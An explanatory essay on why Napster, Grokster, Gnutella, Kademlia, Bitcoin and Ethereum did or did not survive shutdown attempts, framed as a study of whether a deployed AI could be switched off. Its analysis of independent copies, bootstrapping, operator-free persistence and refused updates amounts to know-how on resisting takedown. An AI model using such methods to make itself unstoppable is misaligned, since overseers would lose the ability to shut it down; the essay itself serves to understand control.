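# How permissionless blockchains resist shutdown, and what that means for controlling deployed AI

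## Shutting down a program, and what file-sharing networks changed (1999–2008)

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers hold identical copies of it and add to it in batches, called "blocks", under shared rules. It is permissionless if anyone may join and use it without approval. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, records payments. Ethereum, which began in 2015, also stores and runs programs that its users write. No company owns either network. Thousands of people and firms in many countries run the computers, and when one computer drops out, the others keep working from the same record.

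This matters for AI safety as well as for finance, because plans for controlling a dangerous AI system usually assume that somebody can switch it off. Today somebody usually can. A model is a large file of numbers (its weights) that does nothing until a computer runs it, and one company normally controls both the file and the computer. If a system ran on machines with no common owner, a government or the developer would have to find another way to stop it. People who call such systems unstoppable tend not to distinguish between the program, the network that runs it, and the people and hardware on which both depend. The differences are clearest in an older technology, the file-sharing networks that record companies and film studios tried to shut down from 1999 to 2008.

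### What a takedown order acts on

Suppose a court wants to shut down an ordinary web service, such as a site that translates documents. A small company wrote the program, rents a server from a hosting firm and owns the domain name.

| Part | In the translation service | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program as a file, which anyone who has it can copy | The company deletes its own copies; copies in other hands survive |
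| Running copy | The program at work on the rented server | It stops when someone ends it or cuts the power |
| Platform | The hosting firm's machines, and the rules under which they run customers' programs | The firm drops this customer and carries on serving the rest |
| Front end | The website at its domain name | Visitors get an error, though the program behind it may still be running |
| Operator | The company and its staff | Fines, an injunction or prison, and a duty to do everything above |

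One letter to the company or the hosting firm is normally enough to shut down the translation program, because only one copy is running and either of them can stop it. The code may well survive on a former employee's laptop, but it won't translate anything until someone sets it up again.

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2003), the US District Court for the Central District of California illustrated this sort of control with an earlier case about Netcom, a 1990s internet provider. Netcom briefly held its customers' postings on its own servers before sending them on. It could delete a posting during that time, and it had suspended accounts on at least 1,000 occasions. The court contrasted Netcom with a landlord, who has no say over what a tenant does in the building once they have signed the lease. Much of the litigation over file sharing depended on whether a software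 company was more like Netcom or more like the landlord.

### Nodes, hashes and keys

A node is a computer that runs a network's software and exchanges data with other nodes. The translation site's customers all connect to one server, but nodes in a peer-to-peer network exchange data directly, so each user's computer also acts as a server for other users.

Strangers may send the wrong file, and downloaders usually protect themselves by checking its hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that is the same for every exact copy. In a later order in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2007), the US District Court for the Central District of California gave the example of a recording of Louis Armstrong singing "What a Wonderful World" that lasts two minutes and sixteen seconds. All unaltered copies of that file have the same hash, but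 trimming one second changes the hash. A downloader who knows the right hash can therefore check a copy from anybody, while a censor who blocks files by their hashes will miss even slightly altered copies.

Cryptographic keys provide a related check for messages. They often come in pairs, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner signs a message with the private key, anyone can check the signature with the public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge it. A node can therefore accept an instruction relayed by a stranger's computer, as long as the signature is valid. Authority over a system can thus depend on who holds a private key. A court can order a person to use or surrender that key but cannot work it out itself.

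### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose that authorities try to remove N running copies of a program and that they succeed against each copy independently with probability q. The chance that they remove every copy is q^N. If q is 0.99 and N is 1,000, that chance is about 0.00004, or one in roughly 23,000. On average ten copies survive, and one is enough to make a thousand more. For even odds of removing everything, the authorities would need to succeed against each copy about 99.93% of the time.

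All this depends on the copies failing independently. If a single hosting firm holds all thousand copies, one order to that firm decides whether they all survive, and the chance of losing everything is 0.99. With a hundred copies at each of ten firms, the chance is still 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The exponent is the number of separate things that have to fail, which can be far smaller than the number of machines. A shared weakness also raises the risk. If there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys every copy wherever it is, such as a faulty update that every node installs, the chance of total loss is at least 1%, some 230 times the figure for independent copies.

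A program can run on many more machines than it has independent copies. Napster operated some 150 servers, according to a court's *DMCA Ruling* in the case against the company, but they all had one owner, so for legal purposes the number of independent copies, N, was one.

### Napster's index

Napster appeared in 1999 and let people copy music from one another's computers. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes how it worked. A user installed Napster's free program and put songs in a folder. The program sent the songs' names to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of what was available at that moment. The songs stayed on the user's computer. When another user searched for a title, a server checked the directory and sent back the internet address of someone who had the file.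 The two computers then connected directly, so the music never went through Napster's servers.

Napster's program and the music were both on users' computers. The company held only an index, but that was enough for the plaintiffs' case. The Ninth Circuit declined to hold Napster liable merely because its system could be used for infringement, and looked instead at what the company knew and could do. The record industry had notified Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster could find such files in its index, and it had reserved the right to close any user's account for any reason. The court treated the index as premises that Napster had the ability to police. A modified injunction later in 2001 effectively shut the service down, and the company settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for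 Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. Users still had their songs and Napster's program, but they could no longer use it to find each other.

### Searching without an index

The obvious fix was to do without the company's list. Grokster and StreamCast, two firms that competed for Napster's users, distributed programs that did this in different ways. The US District Court for the Central District of California described both in 2003.

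Grokster's program used a technology called FastTrack. Some users' computers served as "supernodes", which collected the file lists of the ordinary nodes around them and relayed searches to other supernodes. A computer could be a supernode one day and an ordinary node the next, depending on the resources available. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, had moved to an open system called Gnutella, which had no supernodes at the time. A Gnutella node sent a search to its neighbours, and they passed it to theirs, until the search reached someone who had the file or the request expired.

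Computer scientists call this flooding, and it creates a lot of traffic. If every node has four neighbours and passes each new request to the three that didn't send it, a search that travels seven steps can generate more than 4,000 messages. Limiting the number of steps keeps the traffic manageable, but a search can then miss a rare file on a computer just out of range.

Gnutella was still vulnerable at the point where new computers joined. To join, a computer had to contact one that was already connected, and it normally got an address from a public directory. Morpheus came preset with particular directories to try, but StreamCast ran none of them. Users could also type in an address from a friend, so closing the directories would have inconvenienced newcomers without shutting down the network.

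A distributed hash table makes search more efficient. It splits an index into small pieces, stores each piece on a few nodes, and has a rule for working out which nodes those are. *Kademlia* (Maymounkov and Mazières, 2002) describes a widely used design. Every node picks a random label of 160 binary digits, and every item in the index has a label of the same length, typically the hash of a file. (The paper calls an item's label a "key", but it is unrelated to cryptographic keys.) The distance between two labels is their "exclusive or", the binary number that has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Labels that share their leading digits are therefore close. With four-digit labels, for example, 1011 and 1001 give 0010, a distance of 2, while 1011 and 0011 give 1000, a distance of 8.

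Each node keeps a short list of contacts for every range of distance (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on), so it has addresses for most of its close neighbours and a few distant nodes. To find an item, a computer queries the contacts it has that are nearest to the item's label. They reply with the addresses of nodes that are nearer still, which the computer queries next. Each round matches at least one more leading digit, which cuts the remaining distance by half. A search in a network of n nodes therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, or about twenty for a million computers.

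A node that publishes an entry places it with the k nodes closest to its label, where k might be 20, and those nodes copy it again every hour. Maymounkov and Mazières assumed that even a newly arrived node has a 50% chance of staying online for an hour. If nodes leave independently, the chance that all twenty leave before the next round of copying is 2^-20, or about one in a million. Independence is a fair assumption when nodes leave because people close their laptops, since random labels spread the copies across computers in unrelated places, but not when all twenty run software with the same flaw.

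BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a large file pass pieces of it to one another, first relied on servers called trackers to connect them. It later added a distributed hash table, the "Mainline DHT", which the hosting company Pulsed Media lists among the applications of Kademlia. After that, no single party had to maintain the list of who had which file. Users still had to get the file's hash from somewhere, usually a website, which had an operator and a domain name.

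### Suing the distributor

The studios and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast over their users' copyright infringement, but at first they lost. The district court found in 2003 that if either company closed and switched off every computer it controlled, users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption. This design left the companies unable to stop a particular infringement when they learned of it, so knowing about it didn't make them liable. According to a note by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the appeals court agreed in 2004 and distinguished the systems by their methods of indexing.

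In 2005 the US Supreme Court took a different approach to the companies' liability. It held that anyone who distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement (WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, publishes the full opinion). There was plentiful evidence of that object: StreamCast had advertised itself as the alternative to Napster, neither company had tried to filter anything, and both sold advertising that became more valuable as more people came for free music. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and the justices acknowledged that plaintiffs sue distributors because suing each infringer might be impossible.

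Grokster's decentralised design thus did not protect it once there was evidence of its purpose. In November 2005 it agreed to pay $50 million and to stop distributing its program. The order could not recall copies already distributed. The legal news service Out-Law reported at the time that people who had the software would still be able to use it, though they could still be sued themselves. Stereophile's *Grokster Gone, RIAA Gloats* cited an analyst's count of 9.3 million users on peer-to-peer networks in October 2005, up from 6.3 million a year before. The October count came after the Supreme Court's ruling but before Grokster closed, so it gives some indication of how little the ruling deterred people at first, but does not measure the effect of the closure.

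The film industry expected a slower decline. Dan Glickman, who led its trade association, told the Associated Press reporter Bridis that the settlement barred Grokster from maintaining its software or network and that the system would degrade as a result. Programs do decay without a maintainer, but this reasoning applies less well to Grokster. The company had never had access to the source code of the program it gave away, and the underlying technology belonged to another firm, which was still in business.

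StreamCast did control its own code, and it fought on. After losing on liability in 2006, it built a filter for copyrighted files, added it to a new version of Morpheus, and repeatedly prompted users of older versions to upgrade. It told the US District Court for the Central District of California that it could not force them to. In December 2006 and January 2007, only about a third of download sessions came from the filtered version. Two competitors could not force upgrades either. The judge took this into account when writing the injunction. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2007) explains that the injunction let StreamCast keep distributing Morpheus, with an effective filter in future versions, and required it to encourage users of older versions to upgrade. A special master, an independent expert appointed by the court, would supervise.

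The plaintiffs had wanted StreamCast to stop all infringement through its software. The judge recognised that this was impossible, according to *Grokster Case Lumbers On; Judge To Issue Permanent Injunction*, a post on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton computer science blog. The blog had earlier defended a brief in which computer science professors argued that users decide what runs on their own machines and can refuse an update or restore the old version. A developer who wants to be able to change or stop a program later has to build in that ability before releasing it, and even then a determined user may be able to remove it.

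American law has since narrowed distributors' liability. In Cox v. Sony, decided on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the defendant induced the infringement or tailored its service to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A company that behaved as StreamCast did would still lose, but one that offers a general-purpose service and says nothing about what some customers do with it now has a stronger defence.

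### Random failure and targeted attack

A surviving copy is of little use if no one can reach it, so how the nodes are linked matters as well as how many there are. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They placed the links in one at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four. They built the other by adding one node at a time, and the probability that a new node linked to an existing one was proportional to the number of links the existing node already had. This process produces a "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have very few links and a handful of hubs have a great many.

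They then deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between any two that remained. In the scale-free network, deleting 5% of nodes at random left this average unchanged, because nearly all the nodes had few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. When they kept deleting the most linked nodes, the network broke into fragments once about 18% were gone. The evenly linked network broke up at about 28%, whether they deleted nodes at random or by number of links. Under random deletion, the scale-free network had no such breaking point at any plausible level of failure and shrank a node at a time.

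Real networks were more lopsided than the model. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each a provider's or an institution's network, removing a random 2.5% of nodes had no effect on path length. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing the best-connected 3% or so split the map into disconnected pieces. Removing the best-connected 6.7% did the same to a sample of 325,729 web pages.

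*Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) observes that the robustness of scale-free networks is famous, but its caveats are much less well known. One caveat for file sharing is that Albert and colleagues deleted nodes from a fixed map, whereas a Gnutella or Kademlia node that loses a neighbour looks for another. They also assumed the attacker had a perfect map. FastTrack's supernodes were hubs in the model's sense, but a user's computer could gain or lose that role overnight, so a list of them would have quickly gone out of date. Both points favour the defender, but it helps the attacker that a network can become useless for finding anything well before it breaks into pieces.

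### Taking down a peer-to-peer network

GameOver Zeus shows what a well-organised attacker can do. It was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected without their owners' knowledge, and it was used to steal banking passwords. Unlike earlier versions of Zeus, it had a peer-to-peer structure, in which infected machines got their instructions through one another. Security researchers estimated that it contained 500,000 to a million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million.

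In June 2014, the US Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* that it had disrupted the Gameover Zeus botnet. Police forces in more than ten countries and many security and internet companies took part. Under court orders, they redirected the infected computers' automatic requests for instructions to substitute servers. Prosecutors also charged a Russian man, Evgeniy Bogachev, as an administrator of the botnet. About six weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%.

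These are the department's own figures, but they are plausible, and they count against the idea that having many copies protects a program from shutdown. More than two thirds of the copies survived, and the operation still succeeded because the criminals could no longer direct them. Morpheus, unlike the botnet, didn't need its operator. Its users wanted what it did and kept it running for their own reasons, which is why the courts could make StreamCast comply and still leave most downloads unfiltered. How long a peer-to-peer program outlasts its operator depends a good deal on whether the computers' owners want it there.

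### No agreed record, and no pay

Wanting a file gave users little reason to keep sharing it. Grokster and StreamCast earned money from advertising, but nobody paid users to leave their computers on after a download had finished. Maymounkov and Mazières designed their system to cope with users leaving. Data from Gnutella showed that the longer a node had been online, the more likely it was to stay, so their nodes favour old contacts over new ones. Entries in the table generally expire after 24 hours unless the original publisher renews them. A popular song stayed available because thousands of people wanted it, but an obscure one disappeared, even without a court order, when its last owner logged off.

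The networks also had no record on which all the nodes agreed. Two nodes could return different lists of who held a file, with no procedure for deciding between them. This hardly mattered for music, since a finished recording doesn't change and a hash shows whether a copy is good. Digital money, however, requires agreement on the order of transactions. If Alice owns one coin and signs it over to both Bob and Carol, both signatures are genuine, and nodes that receive the two messages in different orders will disagree about who owns the coin. Before Bitcoin, a company with a server decided which came first, and a court could shut it down as it had Napster. Bitcoin let the nodes settle the order among themselves and paid those that did the work.

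## Bitcoin: a network that agrees and pays without a central server (2009–2014)

In October 2008 a programmer using the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto announced a new electronic cash system on a mailing list for cryptographers. *Bitcoin*, the nine-page paper that sets out the design, addresses the problem of someone spending the same coin twice. Without a company to check payments, the only way to be sure that a coin has not already been spent is to know about every payment. Nakamoto therefore proposed sending every payment to all nodes and having the nodes agree on the order of the payments. Nakamoto released the software in January 2009.

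### From signature to confirmation

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob one bitcoin. Her wallet, the program that holds her private keys, writes a transaction that points to the earlier payment in which she received the coin and names Bob's key as the new owner. The wallet then signs the transaction with her private key. A bitcoin is a chain of such signed transfers. If the transaction takes in slightly more than it pays out, whoever records it keeps the difference as a fee.

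The wallet announces the transaction to a few nodes. According to *P2P Network*, a page of Bitcoin's developer documentation, a node that accepts the announcement asks for the transaction and forwards it to its own neighbours if it is valid. To be valid, the transaction must have a genuine signature, and Alice must not have spent the coin already. The transaction doesn't have to reach every node. In the mailing list discussion *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), Nakamoto told the cryptographer Hal Finney that a transaction known to 90% of nodes has a 90% chance of getting into each new block.

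Bob shouldn't ship anything yet, because Alice may have sent other nodes a transaction that pays the same coin to Carol. Miners settle which of the two counts. Each miner collects valid transactions into a candidate block, which can contain either payment but not both, since other nodes would reject a block that spends a coin twice.

### Proof of work

Nakamoto tied each node's influence over the choice of candidate to its computing power, which is expensive to fake. If every internet address had one vote instead, anyone who could obtain enough addresses would control the choice.

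Each block has a short header containing the hash of the previous block's header, a hash that summarises all the transactions in the block, and a number called the nonce, which the miner can change at will. The miner hashes the header and compares the result with a target. If the result is too high, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody can predict which nonce will work, so a miner's chance of success depends on how many attempts it makes. Other nodes can check a successful result almost instantly. In February 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026), miners were making about 10^21 attempts per second, or about 6 × 10^23 per block at one block every ten minutes.

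The winner sends the block to its neighbours. Every node that receives it checks the work and all the transactions before passing it on. Miners accept the block by starting on a new one whose header contains its hash. These hashes join the blocks into a chain. If somebody altered an old payment, the hash of its block would change and the next block would no longer point to it. A forger would have to redo the work for that block and every block since.

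Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time. Each node then works on the block it received first but keeps the other in case that branch gets ahead. The next block normally breaks the tie, because nodes always follow the branch that contains the most work. If a coin's owner pays it to Bob on one branch and to Carol on the other, only one of them ends up with the coin. Bob's payment has one confirmation when it is in a block on the winning branch, and gains another with each block added on top.

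Finney asked whether honest nodes could do anything if they detected an attacker replacing part of the record. Nakamoto said they could not, because nodes that joined later could not determine which branch had come first. The branch with the most work therefore has to win, even when every node present can detect that it is an attacker's.

### An attacker who is catching up

The number of confirmations Bob should wait for depends on the chance that Alice could still overtake the honest branch with her own. Let q be the probability that Alice finds the next block, which is her share of the total computing power, and let p = 1 − q be the probability that the honest miners find it. Nakamoto calculated the chance of overtaking by adapting a classic problem about a gambler trying to win back losses.

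Let x be the chance that Alice ever makes up a deficit of one block. With probability q she finds the next block and has made it up at once. With probability p the honest miners find it, and she has two blocks to make up, which she manages with probability x². So x = q + px², and when q is smaller than p the relevant solution is x = q/p. To make up z blocks she has to do this z times:

chance of catching up from z blocks behind = (q/p)^z

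If Alice has 10% of the computing power and is five blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (0.1/0.9)^5, or one in 59,049. If she has half or more, she is certain to catch up.

Bob's risk is higher than this, because Alice could have been working on her branch in secret while he waited, and he doesn't know how far she has got. Nakamoto averaged over her possible progress and put the risk after five blocks at 0.0009137, just under 0.1%. *Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) showed that this is too low, because Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners find their five blocks in exactly the average time. They sometimes take longer, which gives Alice more time to work. The correct value is 0.0017818, almost twice Nakamoto's figure, and Bob needs six blocks to get below 0.1%. Against an attacker with 30% of the computing power he needs 32 blocks rather than Nakamoto's 24,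 and against one with 45% he needs 539, which take several days to mine.

No number of confirmations brings the risk of a double-spend to zero, but waiting for six had become customary. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, pointed out that this number rests on two arbitrary choices, assuming that an attacker has no more than 10% of the network's computing power and accepting a 0.1% risk.

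### Copies, addresses and rewards

Every full node in Bitcoin checks the entire record, and many keep all of it, whereas Kademlia splits its index into small pieces across the nodes. Any surviving copy of the record can replace the others. A new node gets the first block with the software, downloads the rest from unknown nodes, and checks every block itself. It also compares the chains that several neighbours offer, so a dishonest neighbour can't get it to accept an inferior chain as long as one of the others is honest.

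A new node must first find other nodes, and Gnutella was vulnerable at this step. The 2009 Bitcoin software relied on a public chat system, and an outage or a ban from the channel could have kept new nodes out, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin P2P network design*. Later versions look up several domain names, run by volunteers, that return the addresses of active nodes. If none of these responds within 60 seconds, the main program tries a built-in list of several dozen addresses. A user can also enter an address by hand. Once connected, a node receives more addresses from other nodes and saves them, so it rarely needs the domain names again. Seizing the domain names would therefore make it harder for new nodes to join, with little effect on those already running.

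File-sharers earned nothing by leaving their computers on, but a Bitcoin miner who finds a block may add a transaction that pays them newly created coins plus the fees from the block's other transactions. The reward began at 50 bitcoins and halves about every four years, and Nakamoto expected fees eventually to replace it. Miners can't spend a reward until the chain has grown by another 100 blocks, which takes about 17 hours, and they lose it if the network abandons their branch in the meantime. People who run nodes that only check and relay transactions and blocks get no reward. They run them for their own purposes, as people did with Morpheus.

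When miners drop out, the rewards attract replacements, since anyone with suitable hardware can start mining without permission. A miner's expected income per attempt depends on the difficulty, the reward, the fees and the price of bitcoin, but not directly on the number of other miners. If half the miners disappear, the rest win a larger share of the blocks, but the blocks come less often. Apart from any rise in fees, mining becomes more profitable only when the difficulty falls, so replacements have less reason to join before then.

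### The difficulty adjustment

The difficulty measures how many attempts a block takes on average. Nodes calculate it from the timestamps in the record, so nobody has to announce it. *Block Chain*, also part of the developer documentation, gives the rule, which applies every 2,016 blocks:

new difficulty = old difficulty × two weeks ÷ actual time

At ten minutes each, 2,016 blocks take exactly two weeks. In one step the difficulty can rise to at most four times its old value or fall to no less than a quarter of it. (Through a programming slip, the software measures the time across 2,015 blocks rather than 2,016, which makes very little difference.)

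Suppose half the computing power disappears just after an adjustment. Blocks now take 20 minutes on average, so the next 2,016 take 28 days instead of 14. During that time, the network has room for only half as many payments a day, because each block has a maximum size. The difficulty is then multiplied by 14/28, or one half, and blocks again take ten minutes on average with half the computing power.

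If the loss comes midway through a period, the first difficulty adjustment comes sooner, but full correction takes two adjustments. The first 1,008 blocks have taken seven days and the rest take fourteen, so the difficulty falls by only a third. Blocks then take a little over 13 minutes until the next adjustment, almost 19 days later.

Larger losses are much harder to absorb. The table assumes that they happen just after an adjustment and that no replacements arrive.

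| Computing power lost | Time per block | Wait until the next adjustment | Time per block after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 28 days | 10 minutes |
| 75% | 40 minutes | 56 days | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 140 days | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 3.8 years | 4 hours 10 minutes |

One adjustment isn't enough in the last two rows because the size of each adjustment is limited. After a 99% loss, users would be unlikely to wait four years. They could agree on new software with a lower difficulty, but that would be a hard fork, a rule change that splits the network unless everyone adopts it. The automatic mechanism copes well with losing half or even three quarters of the miners. After larger losses, recovery depends increasingly on people coordinating.

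### Stopping the network, and lesser kinds of harm

Halting the network completely would require every miner to stop and everyone with a copy of the record to refrain from starting again. Destroying the record for good would require finding every copy, including offline ones. For practical purposes, the network would stop working well before a complete halt. A lone miner with a millionth of the previous computing power would need about 19 years to find one block at the old difficulty.

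People who talk about shutting Bitcoin down often mean something less than this.

| Effect | What causes it | What happens to payments |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Many miners stop at once | They wait longer, until the difficulty falls or new miners arrive |
| Splitting | Communications fail between regions, or nodes follow different rules | Each side records its own |
| Rewriting recent records | An attacker overtakes the honest branch | Some that looked complete disappear |
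| Cutting off users | Someone blocks their connections, or closes the exchanges and websites they rely on | Those users can't pay, while the network carries on |

A split can happen by accident. In 2013, newer versions of the software accepted a block that older versions rejected, and the chain divided. According to the developer documentation, the remedy was to temporarily restrict the upgraded nodes so that they agreed with the older ones again. Having thousands of independently owned copies did not protect the network from a difference between two versions of the same program, and people had to step in to repair the split.

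### Majority attacks and routing attacks

Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can overtake the honest branch from any distance behind. Nakamoto argued that this would be of limited use to a thief. The attacker could take back their own payments, but could not spend other people's coins without their keys or create coins at will. Nodes reject invalid transactions however much work a block contains. Nakamoto thought a greedy attacker with that much computing power would earn more by mining honestly.

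This is a good argument about thieves, but it doesn't cover a government willing to pay to shut the network down. Rosenfeld described how a majority attacker could ignore everyone else's blocks and leave all transactions out of its own. The other miners would earn nothing and give up, making the attack easier to sustain. Blocks would keep appearing, but no payments would go through. Rosenfeld saw this as an attempt to destroy Bitcoin, and expected Bitcoin either to collapse or to move to modified rules.

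How hard it is to gain a majority of Bitcoin's computing power depends on where the existing miners are. An outsider would have to install more computing power than all of them have together. A government with most of them on its territory could order them to cooperate, and would need only slightly more than half of the existing computing power.

Routing attacks target the connections between nodes rather than the miners. Someone who runs one of the domain names that new nodes look up, or who controls a new node's internet connection, could return only the addresses of their own nodes. The new node would then be cut off from the real network and see only the attacker's version of the record. The attacker still couldn't forge signatures or produce blocks without doing the work, but might convince a merchant that a payment had gone through when the rest of the network had no record of it. A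 single connection to an honest node would reveal a chain with more work, so the documentation advises against relying on the domain names alone.

Suppose a break in communications separates 30% of the computing power from the rest for a day. The smaller side finds about 43 blocks and the larger side about 101. When the connection returns, every node switches to the branch with more work and drops the smaller side's blocks, so the miners who found them lose their rewards. Most of the payments in the dropped blocks can go into later blocks, but not those whose senders spent the same coins on the larger side. The network keeps running throughout, but anyone on the smaller side who relied on a confirmed payment may lose money.

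### "No office to raid"

When a member of the mailing list objected that cryptography would not solve political problems, Nakamoto agreed, and hoped only to "gain a new territory of freedom for several years". Nakamoto wrote that governments were good at "cutting off the heads" of networks like Napster, but that Gnutella and Tor (which conceals its users' internet addresses) seemed to be surviving.

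The policy researcher Jerry Brito wrote that "there is no Bitcoin company to raid, subpoena or shut down" in an article quoted by the blog The Monetary Future (2011). In The New Yorker's *The Crypto-Currency* (2011), the journalist Joshua Davis found "no company in control, no office to raid, and nobody to arrest". Davis contrasted Bitcoin with e-gold, a digital currency that a company had backed with gold. Federal prosecutors charged the company in 2007, and its owners were convicted of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which effectively ended e-gold.

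Bitcoin traders made the same case in a Fortune article, *The Clock is Ticking on Bitcoin* (Roberts, 2011). Two US senators had just demanded a crackdown after press reports that Silk Road, an online drug market, took payment in bitcoin. The traders replied that Bitcoin, unlike Napster, had no central location and would survive in other countries whatever the United States did. Bruce Wagner, who ran a website for beginners, said the Internet "has a way of detecting censorship and rallying around it."

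They were right that there was no company to close. Brito also wrongly called the currency truly anonymous, with "no identities to trace". Every payment is public, and Nakamoto's paper had acknowledged that some transactions reveal that several coins have the same owner. Roberts thought that the government could identify users, make it illegal to run a node and frighten people away, as the entertainment industry had tried to do with downloaders. Such a campaign would not stop nodes abroad, but it could leave Bitcoin with few American users. *Bitcoin* (Grinberg, 2012), a law review article, described many users as anxious about a crackdown.

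Some of the earliest objections were political. Jonathan Thornburg (2009), an astronomer replying to the announcement of the first software, calculated that a million hijacked computers could move $100,000 abroad almost untraceably by sending ten cents each. He concluded that no major government was likely to allow Bitcoin to operate on a large scale. That prediction has failed so far, although the network's computing power fell noticeably when China cracked down on mining in 2021.

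John Levine, another member of the list, thought that criminals would outvote everyone else because they routinely controlled 100,000 or more hijacked machines. Nakamoto answered that honest miners need more power than any single attacker, not more than all criminals combined, and that rival criminals would do better to mine for the rewards. Events supported Nakamoto's answer for a different reason: Davis reported that by 2011 the miners' combined computing power exceeded that of the world's fastest supercomputer, and mining with an ordinary laptop was pointless.

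The same development strengthened an objection from James A. Donald (2008). He expected a few large operators to dominate coin creation, which would make them easier for a state to attack than many small ones, though still harder than a single issuer. Nakamoto had also predicted that specialists with server farms would increasingly run the nodes. Donald also feared that a government-sponsored "security update" would fool ordinary users. Users can refuse an update, as StreamCast discovered, but Nakamoto changed Bitcoin's rules several times in its first two years just by releasing new software. Donald still thought the design more resistant to such attacks than anything he had seen.

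Ray Dillinger, also on the list, doubted that anybody would want to hold the coins. The economist Tyler Cowen had a similar reaction in Marginal Revolution's *Jerry Brito defends Bitcoin* (2011). People kept telling him that the system was invulnerable to government shutdown, but he would still rather have dollars in the Cayman Islands. Demand for the coins affects the network's security because miners pay for electricity in ordinary money and earn bitcoin. If the price fell far enough, many would switch off their machines without being ordered to, and the remaining computing power would be cheaper for an attacker to match.

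## Ethereum: the platform and the programs on it (2015–2022)

Bitcoin's nodes agree on who owns which coins, and the same method works for any record that follows fixed rules. A Bitcoin payment can carry a small script that sets conditions for spending it, such as signatures from two of three keys. But these scripts can't run loops or store data from one payment to the next. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) proposed a blockchain whose nodes would run programs of any kind. Ethereum's currency is called ether.

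### Deploying and calling a program

Ethereum's shared record is a list of accounts, each with an address and a balance of ether. People control ordinary accounts with private keys, as in Bitcoin. A smart contract is an account with no private key. It holds a program and the program's data, and under Ethereum's rules only the program can spend the account's ether or change the data.

To deploy a contract, the author puts the code in a transaction, signs it and pays a fee. Once a block includes the transaction, every node stores the code at a new address. Nodes calculate this address from the author's address and the number of transactions the author has sent, so they all get the same one without anybody assigning it. *Deploying smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that the contract then has an address like any other account.

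One of the whitepaper's examples is a name registry written in only a few lines of code. A user sends it a name and a value, such as the internet address of a website. If nobody has taken the name, the program stores the value under it. Otherwise it does nothing.

A contract runs only when it receives a message from a transaction, or from another contract that a transaction has set off, although the whitepaper compares contracts to "autonomous agents". Somebody with a private key has to start every chain of calls and pay for it.

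### Gas

No general method can tell in advance whether a program will finish, so Ethereum protects nodes from programs that run forever by charging for computation in units called gas. In the whitepaper's scheme, most simple steps cost one unit, and storing data costs more because every node has to keep it. The sender of a transaction sets its gas limit and the price per unit.

Suppose Alice registers a name and allows up to 2,000 units of gas at 0.001 ether each (the whitepaper's illustrative price, far above real ones). The nodes first take 2 ether from her account. Her transaction is 170 bytes and costs 5 gas per byte, or 850 units. Checking the name and storing her value use another 187. That leaves 963 units, so she gets 0.963 ether back and the miner receives 1.037. If the program had run out of gas halfway, the nodes would have undone all its changes, and Alice would still have paid.

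Each block also has a gas limit, which rose to 60 million shortly before an upgrade in December 2025 (The Block, *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*). In spring 2026 the core developers agreed on a minimum gas limit of 200 million after their next upgrade (Beiko, 2026, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*). In October they postponed a test of the higher limit, and at that point the upgrade had no launch date on the main network (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*).

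If each step uses one unit of gas, a limit of 60 million gas allows all of Ethereum's users together 60 million steps every twelve seconds. A single laptop does billions of steps a second. Adding nodes doesn't raise the limit, because each new node repeats the same work as the others. The limit is therefore too low to run a large AI model inside a contract.

### Why deleting a copy changes nothing

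According to the whitepaper, a contract runs on every node that checks the block containing the call to it, including nodes that join years later and work through the old blocks.

Suppose a court orders a hosting firm to delete the name registry from an Ethereum node on one of its machines. Every Ethereum block includes a hash that summarises the state of all accounts after that block. The next time somebody registers a name, the firm's node computes a hash that doesn't match the one in the block, so it rejects a block that the rest of the network accepts. The order has taken one node off the network, and the registry still works for everybody else.

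Ethereum's rules give no privileges to the address that deployed a contract, so by default its author has no more control over it than the hosting firm does. The author can change or stop the contract only if its code checks the caller's address and gives the author's address extra powers.

### When somebody can stop a contract

In practice many authors do write such powers into the code.

| Provision in the code | What the holder can do | What survives |
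|---|---|---|
| Owner key | Use functions closed to everyone else, such as deleting an entry | Whatever those functions don't affect |
| Pause function | Make the contract refuse some or all calls | The code, data and money, until the holder lifts the pause |
| Upgradeable proxy | Send users' calls to a different program | The old program, without the proxy's data or money |
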